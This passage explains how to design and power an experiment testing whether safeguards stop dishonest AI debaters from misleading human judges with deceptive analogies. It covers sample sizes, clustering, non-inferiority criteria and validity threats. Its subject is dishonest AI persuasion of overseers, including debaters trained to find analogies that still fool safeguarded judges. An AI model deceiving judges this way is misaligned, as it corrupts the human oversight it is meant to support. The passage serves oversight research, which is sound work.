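The standard formula for comparing two percentages appears in Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)².

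Suppose judges choose a given side 50% of the time when neither side uses an analogy and 58.6% of the time when that side uses one. Detecting that change takes about 520 judges per group. Comparing debates where that side has the analogy (58.6%) with debates where its opponent does (41.4%) doubles the difference, so researchers need only about 130 judges per group.

| What the researchers want to detect | Judges per condition |
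|---|---|
| A rise from 50% to 58.6% when one side gains an analogy | 520 |
| A shift of 8.6 points, comparing an analogy on one side with one on the other | 130 |
| A shift of 2.9 points, by the same comparison | 1,160 |
| A fall in the shift from 8.6 points to 4.3 under the safeguards | 1,060 |

The third row uses 2.9 points, the lower end of the confidence interval for Liu and colleagues' estimate. Naqvi and colleagues recommend planning for the lower end because published effects tend to be too large. The test in the last row needs many judges because the researchers have to estimate two shifts and then the difference between them. Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 people across ten groups to detect a medium-sized effect, but a good analogy's effect may well be smaller.

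Splitting a study over several manipulations makes each result much less certain. Liu and colleagues had 297 judges for four techniques, or 36 to 40 for each technique on each side. The standard error for a single technique was between 5.5 and 5.8 points. A true shift had to be about 16 points to have an 80% chance of reaching significance, and a true shift of 8.6 points had about a one in three chance. Testing all four techniques properly would have taken about 1,040 judges. The same problem would arise if a designer tested four safeguards separately, so it makes sense to test them together first. If the combination works, later experiments can remove one safeguard at a time.

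The formula assumes that verdicts are independent, but judges who read the same debate share its quirks. The usual allowance is to multiply the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of judges per debate and *ρ* measures how much more alike their verdicts are than those of judges who read different debates. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most values of *ρ* in practice lie between 0 and 0.20. Starting from 1,200 independent judges per condition:

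| Judges per debate | Judges needed if *ρ* = 0.05 | Judges needed if *ρ* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 1,440 | 2,160 |
| 20 | 2,340 | 5,760 |

It is therefore better to have many debates with a few judges each. Having many questions matters even more, because an analogy may work much better on one question than on another. If the true shift varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points, an average over four questions has a standard error of at least 7.5 points, however many judges take part. With 288 questions, the error from this variation falls below 1 point.

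With five judges per debate and *ρ* = 0.05, each condition needs 288 debates and 1,440 judges. If every question appears in all eight conditions, the experiment needs 288 questions and 11,520 judges. Finding enough questions should be feasible, since *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* used 128 questions from each of nine datasets. At the $4.50 that Liu and colleagues paid each participant, the judges would cost about $52,000 before bonuses and fees, which is a lot for a university laboratory but very little for a company planning to train a model on such verdicts.

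### What should count as a pass

The researchers should fix two criteria before they collect any data.

First, when only the dishonest side has an analogy, judges' accuracy with the safeguards must be no more than 5 points lower than with no analogies. Medical researchers similarly use non-inferiority trials to show that a new treatment isn't unacceptably worse than the standard one. *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* defines the margin in these trials as the largest acceptable loss of efficacy. Without a margin, the safeguards couldn't reliably pass the test, because no finite number of judges can show that a loss is exactly zero.

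The non-inferiority margins commonly used in medicine are too lenient for this test. In *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials*, the median margin among the 58 trials that used a difference in percentages was 8 points, which would allow nearly the whole shift that Liu and colleagues found. *Superiority and non-inferiority* argues that the margin should be the smallest difference that matters, and in debate training even a small advantage matters because a debater can exploit it thousands of times. If judges are right 75% of the time without analogies, a loss of 5 points means 20% more wrong verdicts. If they are right 90% of the time, the same loss means 50% more, so the margin should shrink to 2 points to keep the increase at 20%.

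The safeguards pass only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the loss lies below the margin. If accuracy is 75% and the margin is 5 points, this takes about 1,180 independent judges per condition when dishonest analogies do no harm. With the same number of judges, the safeguards would pass only about 40% of the time if the analogies lowered accuracy by 2 points. This test is strict, but the designer can improve the odds of passing by recruiting more judges. A rule that passed safeguards whenever the harm wasn't statistically significant would instead give designers a reason to run small experiments.

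The comparison should include debates without analogies under both the ordinary rules and the safeguards. Complicated safeguards could confuse judges and lower accuracy in every debate, so a dishonest analogy might do little further harm. Researchers could detect this by comparing accuracy in the no-analogy debates under the two sets of rules. Safeguards might also raise accuracy generally while analogies still mislead judges as much as before. Researchers could detect that only by comparing safeguarded debates with and without analogies.

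The second criterion, also modelled on medical trials, is that honest analogies must keep at least half of their benefit. *Interpretation of active-control randomised trials* explains that a new treatment should preserve a set fraction of the old one's effect, conventionally 50%, though some researchers want more. If an honest analogy raises accuracy from 75% to 85% under ordinary rules, it should add at least 5 percentage points under the safeguards. Showing this takes about 1,240 independent judges per condition if the safeguards preserve the full benefit. If honest analogies do not help under ordinary rules, there is no benefit to preserve, and the designer has a good reason to ban analogies instead.

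Without the second criterion, a protocol could pass by making judges ignore every comparison. These invented results show how:

| Rules | No analogies | Honest analogy only | Dishonest analogy only | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75% | 85% | 63% | 11 points |
| Safeguards that make judges ignore comparisons | 75% | 73% | 77% | −2 points |
| Safeguards that expose bad comparisons | 75% | 83% | 74% | 4.5 points |

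In the second row, each side does slightly worse with an analogy than with a literal passage, because judges disregard the analogy but still count the passage. These safeguards easily pass the first criterion and nearly eliminate the shift. But, as with a general warning, honest debaters do worse when they use sound analogies. A designer who only minimised the shift would choose these safeguards over those in the third row, which are better because almost all of their larger shift comes from honest analogies.

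### What could invalidate the result

Easy questions would make any safeguard look good, because a judge who already knows about displacement, for example, won't believe the ship argument under any rules. Researchers should give the questions and answers, without a debate, to a separate group of people and drop any question that most of them get right. They should also confirm that debates without analogies make judges more accurate than this group, since otherwise there is no benefit for the safeguards to protect. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found little or no such gain for AI judges on tasks where the debaters had no hidden text to quote.

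Weak honest debaters cause the opposite problem by making good rules look ineffective. The rules may fail, for example, only because the honest debater never mentions that steel is denser than water. Before the experiment, researchers can ask the debating model each question privately and exclude any it gets wrong. Afterwards, they can record how often the honest debater named the critical disanalogy. They shouldn't discard debates where it didn't, since a misleading analogy may have distracted it.

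The dishonest debater may also be too weak. AI models argue more persuasively for positions they believe, according to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), so a model told to defend a wrong answer may not argue as well as it could. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that all such experiments assume current models can imitate a dishonest system reasonably well. Searching for the most persuasive analogy partly makes up for this weakness, but a debater trained to win would be a better opponent.

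Judges who know that the experiment is about analogies will look for them. Liu and colleagues avoided this by asking about bias only after the verdict. Here, the safeguards include a checklist about comparisons, which draws attention to them. That attention is a legitimate part of how the safeguards work, but completing a checklist could also make judges more careful in general. Judges under ordinary rules should therefore complete a checklist of the same length about something else, such as how clearly each side wrote. Some of the judges' training should also cover tricks that don't involve analogies, so that they don't assume every comparison is a trap.

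Finally, the safeguards might pass only because of the particular questions and analogies used in the test. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication needs new materials as well as new participants, so a second team should write new questions and search for new analogies. The designer should also repeat the experiment after training debaters against the safeguarded judges, because that training gives the dishonest debater many chances to learn which analogies still mislead them.
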